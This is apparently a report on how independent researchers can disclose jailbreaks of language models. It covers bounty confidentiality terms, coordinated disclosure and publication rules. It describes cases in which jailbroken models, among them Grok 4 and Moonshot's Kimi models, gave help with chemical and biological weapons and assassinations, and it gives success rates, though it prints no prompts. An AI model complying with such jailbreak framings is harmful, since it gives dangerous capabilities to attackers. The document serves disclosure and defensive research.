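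Queiroz's paper is more useful as a list of what the original study leaves open than as a second confirmation of its result. Queiroz points out that Bisconti and colleagues didn't separate the effects of metre, rhyme and metaphor, or control for how complex the wording was, so the poems may work because they are unusual and not because they are verse. He also objects that the study is hard to audit, because language models wrote most of the poems and graded the answers, and the team kept the handwritten poems secret. He still calls the effect "robust", though he had no new evidence for it and says in the same sentence that it lacks independent replication.

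His proposed test would help to show whether the weakness extends to another language. It would be a poor check on the original, because a negative result might reflect the change of language, the new poems or newer models. A team checking the original would do better to stay with English or Italian and change only the poems. No outside team appears to have published such a test by October 2026, although one person could run it and it would require only a few hundred answers.

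Other researchers are testing the broader idea behind the preprint. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) puts each of 370 harmful requests into five wordings with the same meaning, for 1,850 prompts in all. It uses wordings fixed in advance and sends identical text to each model, so that differences between models could not come from differences in the prompts. A study like this can show how much wording matters in general, but not whether 20 unpublished poems had the reported effect.

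## Whom can an independent researcher tell before publishing?

An outside test can show that a secret prompt works, but it doesn't fix the weakness the prompt exploits. If a company runs the model, only that company can fix the weakness, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak has good reason to tell the company before telling everyone else. Computer security has a well-established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. AI developers have adopted some of it, but most have left out the part that lets the researcher publish.

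### How software researchers report a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software of a home router. She reports it privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The two sides agree on an embargo, a limited period in which she keeps the finding quiet while the engineers work on a fix. She publishes once customers can install the fix or the period runs out. The deadline gives her some leverage, because customers will hear about the flaw even if the manufacturer ignores her.

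If the same faulty code is in twenty brands of router, or the manufacturer never answers, the researcher can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC has received reports since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. Its staff arrange fixes and an embargo with all the affected companies, then publish an advisory when the fixes are out. By long-standing policy, they normally publish 45 days after the first report even if no fix exists, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by doing nothing.

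### Why prompts fit this procedure badly

A universal jailbreak can affect half a dozen developers that share no code, so each has to find its own fix, and they will finish at different times. If the researcher publishes after the first fix, attackers can try the method on the other developers' models. If she waits for the last one, a single company that never acts can prevent her from ever publishing. The usual compromise is one deadline for everyone, which an institution can set much more easily than an independent researcher the developers don't know.

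It can also be hard to say whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak. A software patch usually removes the flaw, and other people can check that it has, but a model update may only make a jailbreak work less often. If an update cuts a prompt's success rate from 60% to 5%, the developer could fairly call that a large improvement. But a person who tries the prompt 20 times still has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and a slightly different wording may work more often. The researcher and the developer could therefore accept the same figures but disagree about whether the embargo should end.

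They may disagree about severity too. Software companies commonly rate flaws on a public scale from 0 to 10. AI developers mostly grade jailbreaks by their own unpublished criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a finding one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. They also point out that developers have a reason to grade low, because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testers. A shared scale has begun to appear for one subject, cybersecurity, where Anthropic published a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework in 2026, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A researcher whose prompt gets a model to help with biological weapons still has no comparable scale to cite.

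Waiting for a fix makes only limited sense for open-weight models. Barton-Cooper's template got full compliance on 99% of requests from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, when he turned the model's reasoning down as far as he could. On the newer Kimi K3, the figure was 20%. An embargo gives a developer like Moonshot time to repair its hosted service and its next release, but it doesn't change the copies of K2.5 that people already have.

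*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the reporting of harm from AI as largely ad hoc and proposes adapting the software disclosure procedure to machine learning.

### Where a report can go

The table lists the main routes, with the developers' terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026. Companies can change these terms at any time, so a researcher should read the current version before sending anything.

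| Route | What a researcher can report | What happens to the right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty programme | Jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from accepted applicants | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic's bounty programme | The same subjects, from accepted applicants | The researcher needs Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
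| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for computer attacks, from anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; the researcher can publish after agreeing the timing, and can tell other developers |
| Google | No jailbreaks in its vulnerability programme; users can flag individual answers | No agreement, but also no one to agree a date with |
| Meta | No jailbreaks in its vulnerability programme | The same |
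| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | No jailbreaks in its bounty programme; a separate email address for safety problems | The same |
| FLARE-AI, an outside reporting system | A flaw in any general-purpose AI system | Depends on who receives the report |

Any programmes that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run are for traditional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to another user's account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives that Google builds into its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. Neither lets the user describe a method rather than a single bad answer. Google does not acknowledge the first and says it may not act on the second. These options are probably adequate for reporting one offensive reply, but close to useless for reporting a template that works on hundreds of requests about weapons.

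The bounty programmes are also restrictive. A researcher must apply, be accepted and sign before submitting anything, and some bounties have run for only a month or two and covered only one product or one type of attack. Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty's dates or scope has no official way to report it, even at a company with a bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave companies for risk assessment in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades are a poor guide to where a report will get attention, since Google received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that accept jailbreak reports.

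A researcher can also write to a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have staff who can assess dangerous answers. The two institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out computer attacks and compared it with American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. They ran the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. Such a test doesn't measure how easily someone can get past the safeguards, so an institute could learn something new from a jailbreak report. An institute can't order a company to fix anything, but it may have contacts there that the researcher lacks.

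All of these routes suit a researcher who has already shown that a prompt works on harmful requests. They are a bad fit for someone who has a prompt for better reasoning and only suspects that it weakens safeguards, because that person has no harmful answers to send and could break the developer's terms by getting some. FLARE-AI or an institute is probably the best place to raise an untested suspicion, though both may lack the time to look into it.

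### What a confidentiality agreement decides

Coordinated disclosure delays publication, but the agreements for the two bounty programmes can prevent it. OpenAI's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, place all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. Neither agreement sets an end date for these restrictions.

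A researcher who signs has therefore decided what to publish before she knows how the company will rate her finding or whether it will fix the problem. If the company rejects her submission, she may go unpaid and still be unable to publish. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this objection to OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one who worked on the subject wrote that signing was "a lot to ask".

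The wording matters even to an author who never meant to publish the prompt, because "findings" could cover everything else in a redacted paper. If Barton-Cooper had submitted his work under such terms, he would have needed OpenAI's consent to publish his account, which includes success rates for 23 models.

The agreement could do the most harm to a researcher whose prompt improves reasoning but also weakens safeguards. If she submits the prompt to show the second effect, an agreement covering "all prompts" might stop her from publishing the first. She could post the preprint before signing, since the agreement wouldn't remove a paper that is already public. But it might still stop her from adding the prompt later or showing it to a reader who doubts the result. She can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the prompt before signing, which would at least establish that she had it by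 that date. She would be wise to ask the company in writing whether the agreement covers earlier work, and to wait for the answer before she signs.

Signing can also stop a warning from reaching other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether either programme lets a researcher report the same universal jailbreak to a second company, and they say the agreements also keep findings from governments. The order of reports therefore matters, because a researcher who signs first may be unable to tell anyone else. If she first tells the developers and institutes that require no agreement, she can still apply to a bounty programme afterwards, although it might turn her down.

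Katie Moussouris, who assessed the Fable 5 jailbreak claim, built Microsoft's first bounty programme and helped make coordinated disclosure an industry norm. She asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company about its flaws, especially if the company may not pay. Her question is fair for a researcher who wants to publish, but someone who mainly wants the weakness fixed, or needs the money, might sensibly sign. Signing would also suit someone who has already decided to keep everything about the method private.

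### Barton-Cooper's reports

Barton-Cooper began reporting his jailbreak in September 2025, the month he found it. He used official channels where he could find them and informal ones elsewhere, and he describes coordinating between the companies as extremely difficult.

Under SpaceXAI's bounty terms, reports about the behaviour of its models go to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. As of August 2026, he had received only an automated response.

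The company may still have acted. When Barton-Cooper first tried his template, in autumn 2025, Grok 4 was among the models on which it worked most reliably. In later tests the same model complied fully with only 20 of 179 requests. A flag for biological risk often appeared in its visible reasoning just before it refused, which suggests somebody had added a safeguard. Barton-Cooper doesn't know whether his email contributed.

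Even if SpaceXAI fixed the weakness, its silence was a problem. A researcher needs an acknowledgement to know that someone responsible has read her report, and a notice of the fix to know when publishing has become safer. Without either, she has to keep testing the model herself, against its terms of use, to find out whether she can publish.

Barton-Cooper published in 2026, after waiting far longer than an ordinary software embargo requires, and still kept the template private. Withholding it made the publication date less critical, because companies that had done nothing did not suddenly face a public template. But it also removed most of the pressure that a deadline puts on a slow company, since an author who has decided never to publish the prompt can only threaten to embarrass the company, while a software researcher can threaten to publish a working method on day 46.

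### Mindgard and Moonshot

The security company Mindgard waited much less time. In July 2026 its researchers found they could jailbreak two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and get advice on biological weapons and assassinations. They emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays reporting by the BBC. Mindgard published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. It says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month.

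Mindgard published 47 days after its first email, which was not hasty by CERT/CC's customary standard. Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații* reports that Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, also defended the decision by saying that Mindgard had told Moonshot first and had left out the essential details of the jailbreak. Both points count in Mindgard's favour, but by publishing, Mindgard told attackers that two capable models had a serious weakness while the developer had apparently not begun to discuss it.

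Because Kimi is open-weight, waiting longer would have protected mainly the people using Moonshot's own service. One problem in the report was better suited to an embargo. Mindgard believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computing resources connected to it and to reach the internet. A company can fix that kind of flaw on its own machines, and many vulnerability programmes that exclude jailbreaks would accept a report of it. A researcher who finds both kinds of problem could report them separately, so that the security team doesn't dismiss both as complaints about a model's answers.

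When Moonshot did reply, it disagreed with Mindgard in a way that software researchers would recognise, saying that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That may well be true without contradicting Mindgard, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when a particular jailbreak is used. The severity of the problem is also open to question. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard's researchers did not establish whether the advice would work in practice. Moonshot said that it welcomed outside testing and had started an internal review.

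An independent researcher can follow Mindgard's timeline but may not get the same result. Mindgard, a specialist company, received no answer to two emails, but the BBC received one when it asked. Few people working alone can count on a journalist's interest. Mindgard also sells security testing and so gains from publicity, which gives readers some reason to be cautious about its description of the danger.

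### One report for several developers

On 1 July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets anyone report a flaw once and send it to every organisation that needs to see it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) draws on an audit of 12 existing reporting systems, which found recurring problems, including with how easy the systems were to find and what they covered. People who found a flaw often didn't know what to report or where, and the organisations that received reports rarely passed them on.

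The user fills in a web form, and the system turns the answers into a standard, machine-readable report. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that the user can then choose recipients, including developers, government agencies, incident databases and the Software Engineering Institute. The institute can handle the flaw itself or coordinate disclosure among the affected companies, much as CERT/CC does for software. This could give an independent researcher the help of an outsider with the standing to set a deadline, which the developers' own channels mostly lack.

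The reporting system presented in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) was not yet a dependable route when it opened. The paper described it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC, too, can coordinate only with companies that choose to take part. If a report contains a working jailbreak, each additional recipient is another place from which it can leak. A first report can describe the effect and the affected models, and leave the prompt for a private exchange once a suitable person has answered.

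In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave went further and proposed a permanent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. This independent organisation would check who submitters are, grade their findings against a common standard, and notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would observe one limited embargo. When it ended, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers contributed to, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

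Until such a body exists, they ask developers to keep reporting routes open all year, publish their grading criteria and share jailbreak data with each other. They would also like an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already has an agreement for sharing jailbreak data among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

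The proposed limits on confidentiality would be a large improvement for someone in Barton-Cooper's position. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. But the agreements would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, so an author whose prompt is also her contribution to reasoning research could not publish it.

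The clearinghouse would create some risks. It would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. The companies whose failures it publicised would also fund it. The identity checks might deter people who publish under a pseudonym. These risks don't seem serious enough to rule it out, since CERT/CC has long held dangerous secrets about software, and a scattered set of inboxes can leak too. But the design would need more detail than a short proposal can give.

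### Why developers keep the present arrangements

Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right way to handle jailbreaks. Its stated reason, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A bounty works well when an engineer can reproduce a flaw and repair it. If jailbreaks come in endless variants, a company could pay for hundreds of reports and still have the same weakness.

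FAR.AI's own results partly support this view. Its testers combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the leading models of Google and SpaceXAI, so paying for each one separately would make little sense. But they found none in the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers can evidently do much better than Google without waiting for a complete solution. Other researchers have since found a universal jailbreak that gets OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with computer attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, which would make outside reports more valuable than Google's argument implies. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two companies with bounty programmes, though this may only mean that companies that spend heavily on safeguards also tend to run such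 programmes.

Even if Google is right about bounties, it could accept reports without paying for them and at least confirm that they arrived. It has already helped write the severity framework for cyber jailbreaks.

A better justification for confidentiality is that a prompt published before a fix could help people do serious harm, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. A developer might reasonably want silence after the fix too, since a variant of a "resolved" jailbreak may still work, and the original may still work on another company's model. These risks are a strong reason to keep the prompt private, but a much weaker one to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took, which are the facts that would embarrass the company.

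Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that whether a company allows publication depends more on the pressure it faces than on the danger. Anthropic allows publication of cyber jailbreaks but not of those about chemical or biological weapons, and it opened the cyber programme after the Fable 5 suspension gave it an urgent reason to show that it handled such reports well. Their explanation is plausible, but danger could account for some of the difference. Many people defend computer systems and can use a published finding, whereas few could use a finding about biological weapons for defence, and a leak might do more harm.

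They also suggest that fear of lawsuits encourages companies to leave reports unanswered. If a developer acknowledges a warning and someone later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can cite the acknowledgement. Companies clearly worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to leading AI models, and it retreated after public criticism. But nothing shows that this fear explains any particular unanswered report, and outsiders can't tell whether the cause was fear or a shortage of staff.

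Poor reporting channels can push researchers towards worse choices. Many jailbreakers post their findings on the social network X, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it. An author who instead publishes a redacted paper after several unanswered emails has acted more responsibly than the system encouraged her to.

### Legal exposure

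A researcher who reports a jailbreak gives the company evidence, often under her name, that she asked its model for things its usage policy forbids. The most likely penalty is losing her account. A lawsuit is less likely but would be far more serious for someone without an employer's lawyers.

Software companies often include a safe harbour in their disclosure programmes, a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. The promise normally applies only to what the programme covers, so a developer that excludes jailbreaks may remove the legal protection as well as the reporting route. This is one reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave think researchers may not feel safe to come forward.

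In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors asked AI developers to fill this gap. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators, standard flaw reports, and programmes that coordinate these reports when a flaw affects several developers. In return, evaluators would avoid harming real users, protect people's privacy and give a developer the chance to fix a flaw before publishing it. Longpre told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that AI companies lagged far behind software and cybersecurity in finding and fixing flaws.

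A promise of this kind binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests a jailbreak on five developers' models needs five promises. It can't protect her from a prosecutor or from anyone else who claims to have been harmed. The rules must also clearly define good faith, because someone caught misusing a model could call almost any jailbreak research.

Researchers also sought help from US copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. The Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Librarian refused it on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account,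 and the Register concluded that most of the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms.

That refusal left researchers without a clear assurance that the statute doesn't apply to them, though it did not make jailbreak research illegal. Developers still set the terms of service, which are the more practical obstacle. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

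A researcher can avoid the terms of a hosted service by testing an open-weight model on her own computer, although the model's licence may contain restrictions too. But then she can't show that the prompt works on any other model, so a company that runs a different one can easily dismiss her report.

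## What do publication rules and earlier cases in other fields say?

A researcher who has told the developers, or has found nobody willing to listen, still has to choose where to publish the paper. The usual choice is a preprint server, whose rules mostly concern who may post and whether the work looks like research. Some peer-reviewed conferences also have rules about missing materials and possible harm, but these apply only to papers submitted to them.

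### What arXiv asks of an unaffiliated author

arXiv doesn't require authors to have an employer, but most newcomers need someone to vouch for them. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a recognised academic or research institution. Since 21 January, Jones (2026) reports, first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes the astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, as saying that the rule is "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

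An endorser must have posted several papers in the same area in recent years. arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone they know or to look among the authors they cite. The endorser has to confirm that the paper suits the field and that its author knows the basics, but doesn't have to read it closely or check its results. Some endorsers ask for more. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who receives many requests, says in his *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* that he makes three checks, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. A jailbreaker who works under a pseudonym would fail the first check, and arXiv's *Policies for Format Requirements* rule out anonymous submissions anyway.

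The endorser may be the first specialist to see a paper by someone working alone. That could be useful, but an endorser has no duty to consider misuse, and the draft doesn't have to include the prompt.

Volunteer moderators then check that the paper is original, substantive and properly presented. arXiv's published rules don't require the author to supply prompts or code, or to assess how someone might misuse the work, but they can still cause problems for a redacted paper. Links to code or data must lead to a public repository, so an author who withholds the code should say so in the text and not link to a locked folder. In computer science, review articles and position papers must pass peer review before arXiv will consider them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). A paper that reports no experiment but argues that some kind of prompt is dangerous could well count as a position paper.

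CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may also suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. Signs include invented references and stray comments from the model. A paper about prompting may quote such output for good reasons, so its author should mark every quotation clearly. After a suspension, arXiv may ask an author for papers, typically three, that have already passed peer review. An independent researcher with no other outlet would find that especially hard.

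Other repositories differ more on identity and withdrawal than on materials. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, bans anyone who submits work under a false identity, according to SocOpen's *Moderation Policy*. bioRxiv may withdraw a paper if the author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour, but an unaffiliated author has no institution to report them. bioRxiv goes further than arXiv on misuse because its staff screen submissions for possible health or biosecurity risks, but few papers about prompting would belong on a biology server.

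### How a conference handles a missing prompt

USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, has much more detailed rules. For its 2027 meeting, it requires every submission to include an "Open Science" appendix. This appendix lists the code, datasets, scripts and other artifacts that readers need to evaluate the paper's main contributions, and explains how to get them. If the authors can't provide something, they must say why.

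USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make an artifact public, but it still asks authors to submit the artifact for review if possible and to state in the appendix that it will stay private. Only the assigned members of the programme committee can see it, and they must keep it as confidential as the paper itself. An author can therefore keep a prompt from the public and still show it to some of the people who judge the work. This would give someone with no employer or contacts a few qualified readers, who are otherwise very hard to find.

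According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions* for the 2026 USENIX meeting, authors whose reasons for withholding an artifact did not satisfy the reviewers had to hand it over or face rejection. USENIX also expected authors who withheld a dangerous file to share everything else.

The accepted reason has become broader. In 2026 USENIX gave the example of keeping an attack from being used "before defenses are deployed", which suggests a temporary restriction. The 2027 wording has no such time limit. That suits jailbreaks, since a developer may never fix one completely, but it also makes it easier for an author to keep a prompt private permanently.

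USENIX required an ethics appendix in 2026 and only encourages one for 2027, though it still directs authors to the 2026 guidelines. In them, USENIX asks authors to identify everyone the work might affect, describe the possible harms, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. It warns against deciding first and finding the argument afterwards, and accepts that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. It also expects researchers who break a company's terms of service to have weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate.

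Under the same guidelines, researchers should report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait, and say whom they told and what happened. USENIX may reject a paper if the researchers told nobody and can't justify that decision. Owiredu-Ashley informed no developer before releasing *ADVERSA*, and so would have had to persuade reviewers that widely known kinds of framing didn't need reporting.

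These arrangements suit papers about jailbreaks, which USENIX explicitly includes among its topics. They don't help an author whose main claim is that a prompt improves reasoning, because USENIX excludes work that mainly makes machine learning function better. An outside team also can't publish a plain replication of someone else's jailbreak at the 2027 meeting, because USENIX invited replication papers in 2026 but no longer takes them.

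NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, covers a wider range of work and has its ordinary reviewers consider ethics as well as technical quality. When they flag a concern, ethics reviewers usually review the paper too, but NeurIPS (2026) leaves the decision to accept or reject it to the main programme committee. In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before they get access, though a prompt is much harder to control that way.

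If an author posts a preprint and never submits it to a conference, no reviewer asks for the prompt in confidence, decides whether the reason for withholding it is good enough, or checks that the promised code is online. The author can still write the two appendices, and readers would learn a lot from them, but nobody rejects the paper if the appendices are poor.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

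The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, tried to set norms that would apply beyond conferences. Its 2021 white paper makes six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should disclose more in their papers about how they did the work and what harm it might lead to. Leaders should consider possible harms earlier in a project and praise staff who identify them. Conferences and journals should make engagement with possible harms part of peer review and set up a separate process for assessing risky papers.

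Someone working alone can follow all the advice to individual researchers. She can also follow part of the advice to leaders by considering misuse before she starts, although nobody will praise her for finding a problem. Barton-Cooper considered misuse only after he had built his pipeline. The advice to conferences and journals doesn't affect preprints that are never submitted to them.

Disclosing the possible harm can itself be risky. The Partnership wondered whether descriptions of misuse might give people ideas, and suggested that authors could submit them privately with the paper. A conference could easily accept such a confidential statement, but an author who only posts a preprint has to publish the warning to everyone or leave it out.

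The Partnership's guidance on release is more useful to an independent researcher than its recommendations to institutions. It covers the choices of timing and audience that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, as well as restrictions on use and the option of setting a date to reconsider release. Setting a date commits the author to less than promising to release, so it could suit someone who doesn't yet know whether a developer will fix a weakness.

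It also proposes a way for authors to delay a paper without losing credit. They would warn reviewers that they might want a delay and, if the paper was accepted, ask the conference to hold publication until a set date. Meanwhile, they would record the paper in a log to show employers. USENIX already offers a similar embargo, but it lasts only until the first day of the meeting. An independent researcher could more easily use another of the Partnership's ideas, publishing a cryptographic hash.

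The Partnership acknowledged that such norms can fail. In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation releases what it considers the safe parts of its research, and a student reconstructs the system from them. In another, a company claims to be acting responsibly but is protecting its intellectual property. Two real cases, one from virology and one from AI, show how hard these problems are to avoid even with far more help than an independent researcher has.

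### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

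The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board could only advise, and it had never recommended that a journal leave out part of a paper. In December 2011 it announced a unanimous recommendation to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. A redacted jailbreak paper is much the same kind of partial disclosure.

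The board also wanted scientists and health officials with a real need for the details to receive them. Laboratories monitoring outbreaks, for example, could then look for the same mutations in wild viruses. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* took the recommendation seriously, but they first wanted the government to provide a workable way of sharing the details.

No system for restricting access to the full papers was ready in time. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research to allow for discussion. In February, the World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva to consider who would keep the full papers, who would qualify to read them, and who would decide. Countries where the virus was circulating had supplied samples and expected to share in the results. The group concluded that restricted access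 wasn't practical in the short term, and most of its members preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay.

In late March the advisory board met again to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, that knowledge of the mutations could help with monitoring, and that international cooperation on flu depended on sharing information. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, which made the result less alarming than early reports had suggested. Michael Osterholm, a board member, disagreed and complained that the briefing had been one-sided. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence to publish.

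The redacted versions never appeared. The board did not vote again on whether redaction was right in principle, so the reversal is weak evidence that withholding details is always a mistake. It is better evidence that redaction can fail when authors promise access that nobody has arranged. The board also revised its view of the danger once it had more information. An independent researcher who judges her own prompt too dangerous to publish may be wrong in the same way, and she has no board to correct her.

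In both cases, the author could separate the result from the instructions, and some of the people who most needed the instructions were defenders. But Fouchier's methods were much harder to use than a prompt. Someone who had his full paper still needed a secure laboratory, virus samples and years of training, so withholding the methods added less protection than withholding a prompt does.

A fix would also have taken much longer than for a jailbreak, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. A hosted model may be fixed sooner, which gives researchers a better reason to publish the details of a jailbreak eventually.

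The virologists had a national board, a UN agency and two major journals to help them, and those institutions still failed to create an access system in about three months. A researcher who writes a jailbreak paper has none of this help, but she may face an easier problem, because a handful of developers can do most of the repairs and she can contact them directly, even if they reply slowly. Almost anyone could be a legitimate user of a prompt that improves reasoning, so a system for vetting users would be at least as hard to build as the one for flu.

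### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. The Partnership on AI credits this decision with starting the debate about publication norms in AI.

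OpenAI released the remaining models in stages:

| Date in 2019 | Released | Size, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Smallest model | 124 million |
| May | Second model | 355 million |
| August | Third model | 774 million |
| November | Full model | 1.5 billion |

Many researchers objected because outsiders without the full model couldn't test the claim that it was dangerous, and some suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI stated beside the best-known sample, a news story about unicorns that spoke English, that it had taken ten tries. Readers could not tell how good the other nine were. The same doubt applies to any author who prints one striking answer and withholds the prompt.

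Others soon tried to build the model themselves. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made a copy and intended to release it. After talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, because he had come to think that a habit of caution was worth supporting even if this model did little harm. His copy also turned out to be weaker than he had thought.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, chose instead to release a model the same size as the full GPT-2 on 22 August, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Two days earlier, OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet released a model of that size. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

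When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners had found some grounds for concern. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone.

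The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether staged release was a good idea. The delay may have prevented some harm, or few people might have misused GPT-2 anyway. OpenAI could easily have missed spam or propaganda that nobody recognised as machine-written. For the last eleven weeks of the delay, anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the students' version. The clearest benefit was that OpenAI and its partners had nearly nine months to study the risks before the full release.

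An author who withholds a prompt can likewise expect people to complain that the danger can't be tested and to try to rebuild the method. She has less time before they succeed, though. Gokaslan and Cohen needed a large amount of computing, while Barton-Cooper had a working template within an afternoon, so withholding a prompt may delay skilled people only briefly.

A prompt is also harder to release in stages than a model. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first, which let outsiders use a real but weaker model while OpenAI watched what they did. A weakened prompt that still works may show readers how to reconstruct the full one. The author also can't monitor how people use the prompt, because only the companies that run the models can see that.

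GPT-2's main risk was that readers would believe false text, which no company could fix by changing a product. The developer of a hosted model can at least try to fix a jailbreak, so delaying publication has a more definite purpose in that case. But OpenAI had staff to write follow-up reports, universities willing to sign agreements, and enough influence to persuade a student not to release his copy. An independent researcher who asks strangers not to reconstruct her prompt has no comparable influence.

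## How can a researcher decide how much to release?

A researcher working alone has to decide with far less information than OpenAI had about GPT-2, but she can borrow criteria from organisations that have made similar choices. Most of these criteria concern jailbreaks or dangerous biology, so they need some adapting for a prompt meant mainly to improve reasoning.

### The criteria behind the MLCommons release

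Maple and colleagues ask whether a publication merely documents a weakness or also reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They list properties of the weakness that should affect how much an evaluator publishes. They don't say which criterion decided each part of their own release, so the last column of the table gives the criterion that matches most closely.

| Criterion | What it means for an author | Related decision by MLCommons |
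|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm from a successful misuse could be | No results on weapons for individual models |
| Transferability | Whether the method works on other models | The identity of the attacks stays secret |
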